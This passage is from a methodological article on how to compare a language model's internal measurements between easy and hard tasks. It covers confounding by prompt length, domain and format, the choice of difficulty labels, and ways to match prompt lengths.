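# Comparing model internals across easy and hard tasks: how to control for input length, domain and format

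## Internal measurements, task difficulty and confounding

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. Most are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, and anyone with a copy of the model can record the numbers each layer produces. Researchers use these recordings to test whether a model processes hard tasks differently from easy ones, for example by using more layers or reaching its answer at a later layer. They usually run a set of easy tasks and a set of hard tasks through the model and compare the average measurements. But the two sets nearly always differ in more than difficulty. Hard problems tend to take more words to state, and they often come from different subjects, require a different kind of answer and produce more errors. Any of these differences can shift the average by itself.

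### From prompt to next-token distribution

A model takes its input, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. In that version of GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 numbers and stays that size through all 48 layers.

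A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The weights sum to one, so a longer prompt divides the same total among more tokens. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the two steps of layer ℓ as

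$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

leaving out some rescaling. The running total is known as the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

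A hidden state is the vector that the residual stream holds for one token after one layer. A prompt of 200 tokens in a 48-layer model therefore yields 9,600 hidden states. Many researchers use only those of the last token, because the model predicts the next token from that position. After the final layer, the model rescales the last token's hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. To produce a longer response, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so every token of the response also has one hidden state per layer.

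### Four kinds of internal measure

An internal measure is any number computed from hidden states or attention. Researchers often use four kinds to compare easy and hard tasks.

The logit lens applies the model's last step early. The researcher takes the hidden state after an intermediate layer, leaves out the remaining layers and converts it straight into probabilities:

$$\tilde p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

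Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN the final rescaling. The method gives a provisional next-token distribution for every layer, which can show where the eventual answer first ranks top. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied it to short family stories that end in a phrase like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next token should be a kinship word. In all their models, kinship words as a group took up nearly all the probability at a layer around two-thirds of the way up. They separately tracked whether the right kinship word ranked first. This is worth doing when tasks differ in format, since a prompt that makes the type of answer obvious may give a confident early reading long before the correct answer ranks first.

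The logit lens ignores what the remaining layers contribute, and it assumes that an intermediate hidden state already has the form that the output step expects. Barez and colleagues call the second assumption a critical limitation. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. Curth and colleagues deliberately kept the plain version because they wanted to measure how close each hidden state was to a readable answer before further processing. They also found that the depth at which kinship words become readable varies considerably between model families, even though the architectures are similar. It is earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, so the same layer number does not necessarily mark the same stage of processing in different families.

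Sparsity describes how unevenly a hidden state's magnitude is spread over its coordinates. For example, the vector (10, 1, 1, 1) is sparser than (5, 5, 5, 5). Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured sparsity in the last token's hidden state after the last layer and reported that harder inputs give sparser hidden states. Any such measure depends on the coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would change the sparsity. Within a single model the coordinates are fixed, so comparing sparsity between two tasks is still legitimate.

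Measures of layer use estimate how much each layer matters. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divided the size of each layer's contribution by the size of the vector it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the stack. They also skipped one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in later layers' contributions across all positions in the text. From effects like these they computed a depth score, an average layer number weighted by importance. A maximum over many positions has more chances to be large than a maximum over few, so input length can affect the result independently of difficulty. Curth and colleagues instead used causal patching. They altered one relationship in a story, put a single hidden state from the original story back in place, and checked whether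 the original answer returned.

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict labels of problem difficulty. On problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, with labels derived from human results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the labels. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with labels derived from language models' results, the best figure was 0.58. A high correlation shows that the hidden states contain information correlated with difficulty, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by picking up a feature that is merely correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech. A difficulty probe could pick up length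 or topic, so *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested its difficulty probes only on tasks absent from their training data.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether a variable such as length or topic distorts a comparison depends on how it is connected to difficulty and to the internal measure. Epidemiologists and social scientists draw these connections as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and they distinguish three roles a third variable can have.

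*Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* defines a confounder as a variable that influences both the exposure and the outcome, or one that is a proxy for such a shared cause. Here the exposure is difficulty and the outcome is the internal measure. Suppose a researcher takes easy items from a school workbook and hard ones from an olympiad whose problems each fill a paragraph. The choice of source determines both the difficulty and the length of the prompt, and length affects the measure. Length is then a proxy for the source. It correlates with difficulty without being part of it, so the researcher should remove its influence.

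A mediator lies on the causal path from difficulty to the internal measurement. For example, a harder question may leave the model with a flatter next-token distribution, in which no answer stands out, and a hidden state that produces a flat distribution differs from one that produces a peaked distribution. Uncertainty is then one way difficulty affects the measurement, so comparing only hard and easy items on which the model is equally uncertain removes part of the effect.

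A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it biases a comparison only when the researcher selects or adjusts on it. The usual example is answer correctness. Suppose half the items in each set resemble the model's training data, and the measure is 0.30 on these familiar items and 0.40 on the unfamiliar ones, regardless of difficulty. Both sets then average 0.35. Suppose also that the model answers every easy item correctly but only the familiar half of the hard ones. If the researcher keeps only correct answers, as is common when cleaning data, the easy set still averages 0.35 but the hard set falls to 0.30. This difference comes entirely from the selection, since difficulty has no effect on the measure.

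Adding controls is therefore not always safer. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, a guide for psychologists, advises against controlling for colliders and mediators, and *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* points out that badly chosen controls can make an estimate more biased than using no controls.

### Two questions about the same averages

Researchers who compare hard and easy tasks may want to know how internals differ between the tasks as they occur, including any differences due to length and subject matter. Or they may want to isolate the effect of difficulty, with everything else equal. Researchers often don't distinguish between these two aims in their reports.

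For many practical purposes, it is enough to know that an internal measurement predicts difficulty or success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the model starts its response, to predict whether the response will succeed. If part of the signal comes from prompt length, the predictions can be just as good, as long as later prompts have the same mix of lengths and difficulties as the training prompts. A claim about mechanism also requires knowing whether difficulty itself changes the measurement. Jin and colleagues interpret their results causally, as suggesting that "harder inputs drive more concentrated activation patterns". Adjustment helps answer this causal question. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* explains that in medicine, adjustment aims to form groups that would have had the same average outcome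 under the same exposure. Here, the easy and hard items of a given length should be ones that would give the same average measurement if they were equally difficult.

An invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose an internal measure is 0.30 on every short prompt and 0.40 on every long one, regardless of difficulty. Suppose also that 80 of 100 easy items are short and 80 of 100 hard items are long.

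| | Short prompts | Long prompts | Mean of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 80 items at 0.30 | 20 items at 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Hard items | 20 items at 0.30 | 80 items at 0.40 | 0.38 |

The raw means differ by 0.06, but easy and hard items both average 0.30 among short prompts and 0.40 among long prompts. The gap comes entirely from the hard set's larger share of long prompts. That share is 60 percentage points higher, and a long prompt adds 0.10 to the measure, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. Collecting more data, even 10,000 items per set, would lower the p-value but leave the gap at 0.06.

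So the answer to the first question is 0.06, and the answer to the second is zero if length is a confounder. The table can't confirm that it is. If the hard items are long because they involve more steps, and each step takes a sentence to state, then length is a mediator. In that case, 0.06 is the total effect of difficulty, and the zero means only that difficulty doesn't affect the measure except through length. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that confounding, mediation and selection on a collider can all yield the same regression coefficient. A researcher has to decide between them using knowledge of how the items were produced. In the family stories of Curth and colleagues, for example, a two-step story has two sentences before the conclusion and a five-step story has five. Whether the extra three sentences are a nuisance or part of the difficulty depends on how the researcher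 defines difficulty.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the mix is reversed, so that 80% of the easy items are long and 80% of the hard items are short, and difficulty raises the measure by 0.06 at each length, both sets average 0.38. A finding of no difference therefore needs the same scrutiny as a positive one. This applies to the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the depth score does not change with the difficulty of mathematics problems.

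### Where easy and hard sets usually differ

Prompt length is the most obvious difference between easy and hard tasks, and it is sometimes part of the definition of difficulty. Jin and colleagues, for example, count a longer context as one of their four kinds of difficulty. Domain, the subject matter of the tasks, often differs too. Curth and colleagues criticise an earlier study of layer use by Hu and colleagues for defining difficulty too loosely. That study compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, which test everyday language understanding, grade-school arithmetic and contest mathematics, so the subject changed along with the difficulty. Format is the form of the question and of the expected answer, such as a letter, a number or a paragraph of working. It can change even when the question stays the same. For example, a researcher might make a multiple-choice item harder by adding wrong options,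 which also makes the prompt longer.

The remaining two differences, correctness and response length, arise only once the model has responded. Models get more of the hard items wrong, so comparing hard items with easy ones partly means comparing wrong answers with right ones. When the model writes out its working, its responses to hard problems also tend to be longer, which affects any measure that averages over response tokens. Correctness and response length are hard to separate from difficulty and from each other. When Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the hidden states of a small mathematics model in the direction their probe associated with easy problems, the responses became shorter and more of them were correct.

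## How tasks are labelled easy or hard

Comparing easy and hard tasks requires a difficulty label for each task. The label can be a level that people assign, the number of reasoning steps, the share of attempts a model gets right, or an estimate from a statistical model. The same task is often easy by one label and hard by another. Each label also correlates with other properties of the task, so the choice of label partly determines which confounders a researcher has to deal with.

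### Ratings by people and by models

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and gave each a level from 1 to 5. The levels follow the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Each level is relative to one of seven subjects, with level 1 for the problems that are easiest for humans in that subject and level 5 for the hardest. Since Prealgebra is generally easier than Precalculus, a level 5 problem in Prealgebra may well be easier than a level 3 problem in Precalculus.

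The levels in MATH also depend on which contest a problem came from. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school pupils, are often level 1, while problems from the AIME, a much harder invitational contest, are level 5. AoPS's ten-point scale, which *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces, defines its levels largely by contest and question number. On that scale, level 1 includes questions 1 to 20 of the AMC 8, and level 6 includes the last three of the AIME. Hard and easy problems may therefore differ in house style and typical length as well as difficulty. Format is less of a concern in MATH, because every problem asks for a final answer in the same form, even if the original contest was multiple choice.

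A language model assigned the difficulty scores in *DeepMath-103K* (2025), which look like a finer version of the same labels. He, Liang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the AoPS guidelines, asked it to rate each problem six times and averaged the ratings. They took the approach from *Omni-MATH* (2024), which uses the AoPS rating where the contest has one and asks GPT-4o to rate only the rest. Averaging reduces random variation but not any error that GPT-4o makes every time, and He and colleagues acknowledge that relying on model ratings may introduce bias. Studies of educational tests suggest that language models do share consistent errors. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' difficulty estimates agreed more with each other than with the difficulty students actually had. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that all the language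 models it tested struggled to label hard items on a reading and writing test, and that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

Comparing the lowest-rated problems in DeepMath-103K with the highest-rated also means comparing two sources. About 95,000 of the problems, all rated 5 or higher, come mainly from discussions on Math StackExchange, and GPT-4o rewrote the conversational ones in a standard form. The other 8,000, at levels 3 to 5, come from another dataset, SimpleRL.

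### Difficulty by construction

Researchers who generate their own tasks can set the difficulty directly. They can lengthen a chain of reasoning, as in the family stories of Curth and colleagues, or add wrong options to a multiple-choice question. This makes the label exact and lets them produce any number of items at each level with the same subject and vocabulary.

The disadvantage is that the harder items are usually longer. Suppose each reasoning step takes one twelve-word sentence. Two-step items then have 24 words and five-step items have 60, so the two kinds can't be compared at equal length. Adding answer options also lowers the success rate of blind guessing, from 25% with four options to 10% with ten, and that alone can reduce accuracy.

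A task with more steps isn't necessarily harder either. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of rewriting mathematics questions to make them harder, argues that shortcuts can make a long chain of steps easy and that counting steps ignores how hard the arithmetic is. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is one step, but it would be harder for many models than five single-digit additions.

Their results also show that rewriting a question can lower a model's accuracy even when the depth of reasoning stays the same. They collected rewritten questions in which only the surface had changed, such as the phrasing or the formality of the notation. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.6% on originally easy questions and from 62.5% to 43.8% on originally hard ones. When a constructed "hard" version produces more errors, some of them may therefore come from the new wording.

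### A model's own solve rate

A solve rate is the share of repeated attempts that a model gets right. It measures difficulty for the model under study, unlike labels based on annotation or task construction. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten responses per question from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters each. It labelled a question easy if all ten answers were correct, hard if all ten were wrong, and medium otherwise. The easy and hard sets differed between the two models, even though the models were the same size and answered the same questions from GSM8K and MATH.

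If a question is labelled easy only when a model gets every attempt right, the label depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt gets all $n$ attempts right with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.9$ this is 73% with three attempts and 35% with ten, so the question would probably be labelled easy with three attempts but not with ten. Using the solve rate as the label removes the cut-off, but the estimate is still noisy. For a question with $p = 0.5$, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/10} \approx 0.16$ with ten attempts and 0.05 with a hundred. This noise makes a real relation between difficulty and an internal measure look weaker than it is.

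Sampling settings also affect which tasks are labelled hard. Su and colleagues limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and incorrect responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000. Some questions may have been labelled hard partly because the model reached the limit before finishing its answer.

A more serious problem is that the label is defined by correctness. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every sampled response to an easy question is right and every one to a hard question is wrong, so a researcher who compares only correct responses has no hard questions left. Response length also differs with correctness. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, one of the two models, correct responses on MATH averaged 2,460 tokens and incorrect ones 6,106. Length varied even among questions with the same label. The model's responses averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that were easy for both models and 2,833 on those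 that were easy only for DeepScaleR. A perfect score on ten attempts thus covers a wide range of questions, and the label can't rank them.

Very strong and very weak models make this worse, because they leave very few tasks at one end of the scale. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 averaged between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Li and colleagues ran 35 models on 2,000 DeepMath questions, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, solved 95% of them.

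### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of right and wrong answers. For language models, each row of the table is a model and each column a question. The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

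where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $d$ the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is one half. Fitting means finding the values of $\theta$ and $d$ that best explain the whole table.

Li and colleagues estimated abilities of 2.813 for QwQ-32B, −0.135 for GPT-4o and −2.168 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the formula predicts a different solve rate for each model on the same question. If the question has difficulty 1, $\theta - d$ is 1.813 for QwQ-32B, and the predicted solve rate is $1/(1 + e^{-1.813}) \approx 0.86$. The same calculation gives 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B.

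IRT is most useful when different models have answered different questions. Suppose 60% of a group of strong models ($\theta = 2$) solve question A, and 60% of a group of weak models ($\theta = -2$) solve question B. The raw averages are equal, but the formula puts the difficulty of A at about 1.6 and that of B at about −2.4. Both groups must also have answered some of the same questions, so that their abilities can be placed on a common scale. When every model has answered every question, the one-parameter version adds less, because it ranks questions in the same order as the plain average does. Of the answers to a question, only the number that are correct affects its estimated difficulty.

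Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied the method to published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their table for GSM8K covers 5,870 models and 1,319 questions. They sorted each dataset into ten groups by estimated difficulty and tested models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used in the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

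They then compared the estimates with measures based on people or on the text, and most of the correlations were weak. In ARC, a set of school science questions, school grade and expert difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with IRT difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with IRT difficulty in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. The correlation for answer length was 0.56 in MATH, the highest for any measure, but −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A proxy that works in one dataset can therefore fail in another, even within mathematics. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also cautions that human labels mainly reflect how hard people find a question. They are therefore suitable for testing whether a model's internals track human difficulty, but are poor evidence that a model processes a question differently because the question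 is hard for it.

An IRT label depends on the models in the table. A question that is hard for thousands of leaderboard models may be trivial for the model whose hidden states the researcher records. The estimates are also unreliable if there are too few models. Li and colleagues judged 35 insufficient and added 400 simulated ones. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every $\theta$ and every $d$ does not change any probability. Kordi and colleagues fitted each dataset separately, so a difficulty of 1 in GSM8K does not mean the same as a difficulty of 1 in MATH. Finally, a single number can hide more than one ability, as *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* found for planning tasks.

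### Length and failure

Labels based on models' results don't require anyone to add text to the hard items, but they can still correlate with length. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) measured this correlation in *Too long; didn't solve*, using 607 new mathematics problems by experts, each with a single integer answer and a written solution. Five models, including GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted every problem five times. The average failure rate ranged from 42% for GPT 5 to 86% for GPT 4.1.

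Problems with longer statements tended to have higher failure rates, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between word count and the average failure rate across models. The correlation for the length of the reference solution was 0.32. Cabrera and colleagues also fitted a regression that allowed each model its own baseline and its own sensitivity to length. The failure rate rose by 0.118 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the statement's word count, and by 0.137 for the solution's. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the word count corresponds to a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher for statements and 9.5 points higher for solutions. The slopes were similar for all five models. Length left much of the variation between problems unexplained, so it is a weak predictor of any single problem's difficulty.

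The two correlations need different interpretations. The models never saw the reference solution, so its length can't have caused their failures. Solution length is an imperfect proxy for the amount of reasoning a problem requires, because the same problem may have a short and a long solution and writers vary in how much detail they include. The models did see the problem statement. Its length might cause failures directly, or longer statements might contain more conditions to satisfy. Cabrera and colleagues call their findings descriptive and propose further tests with length-controlled versions of the tasks.

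They tested every candidate problem on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking, and rejected or revised those that did not produce failures. If authors often revised problems by adding conditions, this screening would have strengthened the link between length and failure. The figure of 0.28 may therefore not apply to ordinary benchmarks.

### Estimating difficulty from hidden states

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so some researchers estimate difficulty from the model's hidden states instead. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this before the model has generated any of its response. They count a question as harder, "as perceived by" the model, when the expected quality of the model's output is lower.

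Their estimator is a small two-layer network that takes a hidden state from the last layer and outputs a value. For training, the model generates responses to a set of questions, and each finished response receives a reward for its quality. At the end of a response, the network learns to predict this reward. At every earlier token, it learns to predict its own output for the next token, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$. This gradually passes information about the outcome back to the start. For a response of $T$ tokens with reward $R$, the value of the question alone is, in effect,

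$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} R\right]$$

A question counts as difficult if this value is at or below a chosen threshold. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, a question with a longer expected response gets a lower value even when the expected reward is the same, so the estimate mixes difficulty with response length.

To check the estimates, Zhu and colleagues labelled a question easy if the model got three out of three attempts right, and hard otherwise. Two correct answers out of three therefore made a question hard, whereas Su and colleagues would have called it medium. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the method scores a random easy question above a random hard one, so 50% is chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUC was 94% on MMBench, a test with images, but 67% on GSM8K. Using up to six attempts instead of three hardly changed classification performance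 on MMBench, though an unknown number of questions may still have changed label. Estimators trained on Qwen2.5-7B performed at chance on Llama-3.1-8B, with AUCs of 47% and 50%, so each model needs its own estimator.

Zhu and colleagues' method suits their purpose of deciding which questions to sample more, but using its estimates as labels in a study of hidden states would be circular. The network sorts questions by some pattern in the last layer's hidden states, so the easy and hard groups will differ in that pattern whether or not it has anything to do with difficulty. Jin and colleagues measure sparsity in the same layer, so a sparsity difference between groups sorted this way could just reflect the sorting. The same objection applies to labels from other probes, such as the one in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), which was trained to predict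 DeepMath's scores from the last token's hidden state. Labels based on sampled answers avoid the circularity, especially if the researcher uses separate runs to label the questions and to measure the internals.

### What a study should state about its label

A study should state whether its label reflects difficulty for people, for the model under study or for a population of models, or a rating given by a model. It should also report the prompt length, subject mix, task source and accuracy at each difficulty level, so that readers can see which confounders vary with the label.

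| Type of label | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Rating | Who or what rated the items, with which guidelines; whether the scale is relative to a subject |
| Construction | What changes from one level to the next, including the number of tokens added |
| Solve rate | Number of samples, temperature, token limit, cut-offs and the treatment of items in between |
| IRT | Which models and how many; whether the study fitted datasets together or separately |

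Where possible, researchers should repeat the comparison with another type of difficulty label. If an internal measure rises with the model's failure rate but not with the annotated difficulty level, the cause may be correctness or response length. If it rises only with the number of steps built into the task, the added text is the more likely explanation.

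## Matching the length of the prompt

Prompt length is easy to measure, and a researcher can change it without changing the question. For example, they can put three paragraphs of an unrelated essay before an arithmetic problem, which leaves the answer the same. If adding only such text shifts an internal measure, length alone could explain part of any gap in that measure between short easy prompts and long hard ones. Length can affect the measure through attention, token positions, and the averaging of many hidden states into one number.

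### Attention spread over more tokens

Attention computes a score for each token and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights. Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens, and at the last position the one relevant token scores 5 while all the others score 0. The weight of the relevant token is

$$w = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the weight is 148/(148 + 99) ≈ 0.60 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 148/(148 + 999) ≈ 0.13 for one of 1,000. The relevant token and its score are the same in both prompts, but it contributes only about a fifth as much in the longer one. To keep a weight of 0.60 at 1,000 tokens, its score would have to rise from 5 to about 7.3. The increase of 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, the ratio of the two lengths.

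According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), adding any token to a softmax lowers the weight of every token already there, and if the scores stay within fixed limits, the weights must spread out as the text grows. *LaPA²* (2025) calculates that when all scores follow the same distribution, a passage's expected share of attention is its length divided by the total length. The expected share for a 50-token question is therefore 50% in a 100-token prompt and 5% in a 1,000-token prompt.

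Real models vary more than this example. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that attention stays concentrated in some heads and spreads widely in others. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves that the change in a layer's attention output depends on the number of padding tokens and on how high they score relative to the informative ones. If the 999 irrelevant tokens scored −5 instead of 0, the relevant token would keep a weight of 0.96. Some models are also designed to compensate for length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one method, which multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length.

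*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the spreading directly using entropy, which is zero when all the attention goes to one token and $\ln n$ when it is equal for all $n$ tokens. In the example above, entropy rises from 2.5 at 100 tokens to 6.4 at 1,000. The paper compares the same final tokens with different amounts of text before them. The models have 345 million parameters and were trained on texts of up to 8K (about 8,000) tokens. The table gives the average absolute change in entropy relative to 8K.

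| Type of attention | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: every earlier token gets some weight | 0.71 | 1.66 | 2.64 |
| Full, with scores scaled up as length grows | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.31 |
| HiLS: each token attends to a limited number of selected chunks | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The same increase in length had a much larger effect with full attention than with HiLS. These figures don't apply to typical studies of difficulty, whose prompts are often only a few hundred tokens long. They also come from texts longer than any in the models' training data, so some of the change may be due to unfamiliar token positions.

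### Shifted positions and longer averages

Most models encode word order by making attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Inserting text between a fact and the question therefore changes the scores even if the model ignores that text. The size of the effect depends on how the model encodes position. When Hu and colleagues replaced the HiLS model's position encoding with the widely used rotary encoding, the entropy change at 16K rose from 0.10 to 2.37.

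Hidden states also carry information about absolute position. Hu and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's position from its hidden state. In a HiLS model with no explicit position encoding, the probes had 47% less error than a constant guess, on average across layers. In the version from the table, the reduction was 15%. The position of a prompt's last token is the same as the prompt's length, so a difficulty probe trained on last-token hidden states could pick up length instead of difficulty.

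Averaging over tokens can also make a measure depend on prompt length. Suppose every prompt begins with the same 20 tokens of instructions, and the measure is 0.90 on those tokens and 0.30 on all others. The average is 0.60 for a 40-token prompt and 0.36 for a 200-token prompt, although the instruction tokens and the other tokens have the same values in both.

Other summaries grow with the number of tokens. Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, fed texts to six models and computed eight measures of the shape of the hidden states. One of them, the Schatten norm, reflects the overall size of the matrix of hidden states, which has one row per token, and adding a row cannot make the norm smaller. On texts that language models had written from a title, its rank correlation with text length was above 0.7. Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions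 the hidden states occupy, hardly depended on length. The texts averaged between 135 and 250 tokens, so this problem can occur without very long inputs.

### Experiments that add text and keep the task

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) built an early test of this kind in *Same Task, More Tokens*. They wrote 300 true/false questions that each required combining two facts, such as who is younger than whom. They then embedded the facts in irrelevant text to make versions of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 0.92 to 0.68 as the input got longer.

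Levy and colleagues also varied the type of padding. In most models, excerpts from books lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions in the same task, although they had expected the books to be easier to ignore. Irrelevant content can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy also fell when the padding was only copies of the two relevant paragraphs, though it fell less in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

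Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer prompts lower accuracy only because models fail to find the relevant text. They placed filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With essays as filler and prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the relevant text word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24%. Replacing the essays with whitespace made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

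They then blocked all attention to the filler but left its tokens in place. The model could attend to exactly the same text as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the information and the question had changed. With 30,000 blocked tokens, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63% to 42% on MMLU, and from 97% to 47% on a task that required adding three numbers from a list. The shift in positions is the likely cause. Dilution of attention can't be, because the model had no additional tokens to attend to.

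The larger commercial models in the study were less sensitive to length. With whitespace as filler, GPT-4o solved the addition task perfectly at every length, and Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher on GSM8K than with no filler. But newer models can still be affected. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), inserting long unrelated context lowered the scores of four models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking, by 9% to 15% on a set of olympiad problems. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems, so padding a prompt can change the length of the response.

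All these experiments measured what the models wrote, but internals can change even when the answer does not. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) recorded MLP neurons in the programming model OpenCoder-1.5B at the first token of Python elements, such as `for` loops, in prompts with a median length of 55 tokens. Wilam then compared prompts with different amounts of padding before the element. Only 2.4% of the neurons were sensitive to padding for the median element, but 49% were for `for` and 55% for `with`.

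Wilam's method of standardising the activations produced some of this sensitivity. It expressed each activation relative to the neuron's usual values in the same fifth of a prompt, and padding often pushed the element into a later fifth. When Wilam kept the original fifth as the reference, the shares fell to 31% and 40%. Normalising hidden states by relative position can therefore introduce a length effect.

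These results don't supply a correction factor that works for every study, because the effect of length varies with the model, the measure and the padding. A researcher can estimate the effect in a pilot study by padding some easy items to the length of the hard ones and recording the measure before and after. If the measure barely changes, length is unlikely to explain a large gap between easy and hard items.

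### Counting tokens and checking the match

Prompts should match in token count, measured with the tokenizer of the model under study. Word counts can mislead because a formula may count as one word but take ten tokens. Cabrera and colleagues used word counts when they related the length of mathematics problems to failure rates. This gave each problem a single length for all five of their models, but it would be too coarse for matching prompts. The token count should cover everything the model receives, including instructions, worked examples and the formatting that a chat system adds.

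A percentage tolerance is better than a fixed number of tokens. Levy and colleagues accepted any prompt within 70 tokens of its target length, as counted by GPT-4's tokenizer. At a target of 3,000 tokens, the longest accepted prompt is about 5% longer than the shortest. At a target of 250, accepted prompts range from 180 to 320 tokens, so the longest is 78% longer than the shortest. In the attention example, the relevant token's weight is 0.45 at 180 tokens and 0.32 at 320. A 5% tolerance would keep the shortest and longest prompts close in length at any target.

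The researcher should compare the full distributions of prompt length, for example by plotting both, because two sets with the same average length can still give different results. If every easy prompt has 200 tokens, while half the hard prompts have 100 and half have 300, both sets average 200 tokens. But in the attention example, the relevant token's average weight is then 0.43 for the easy set and 0.47 for the hard one. It is also useful to try predicting the difficulty label from token count alone. If the sets match well, the AUC should be close to 50%, but it is also 50% with the lengths above, so this check can't replace the plot.

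Both checks should come after all other exclusions. If a researcher matches 500 pairs and then drops every item that the model answered wrongly, the remaining easy and hard items may no longer match in length.

### Selecting prompts of similar length

The simplest method leaves the prompts unchanged. The researcher pairs each hard item with an easy item whose length is within the tolerance, uses each easy item only once, discards unpaired items, and then averages the differences within pairs. If the hard item is usually longer, a small bias remains even when every pair is within the tolerance, so the researcher should also report the average signed difference in length.

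Length bins keep more of the data. The researcher sorts all items into ranges such as 50–99 and 100–149 tokens, compares hard and easy items within each range, and combines the differences:

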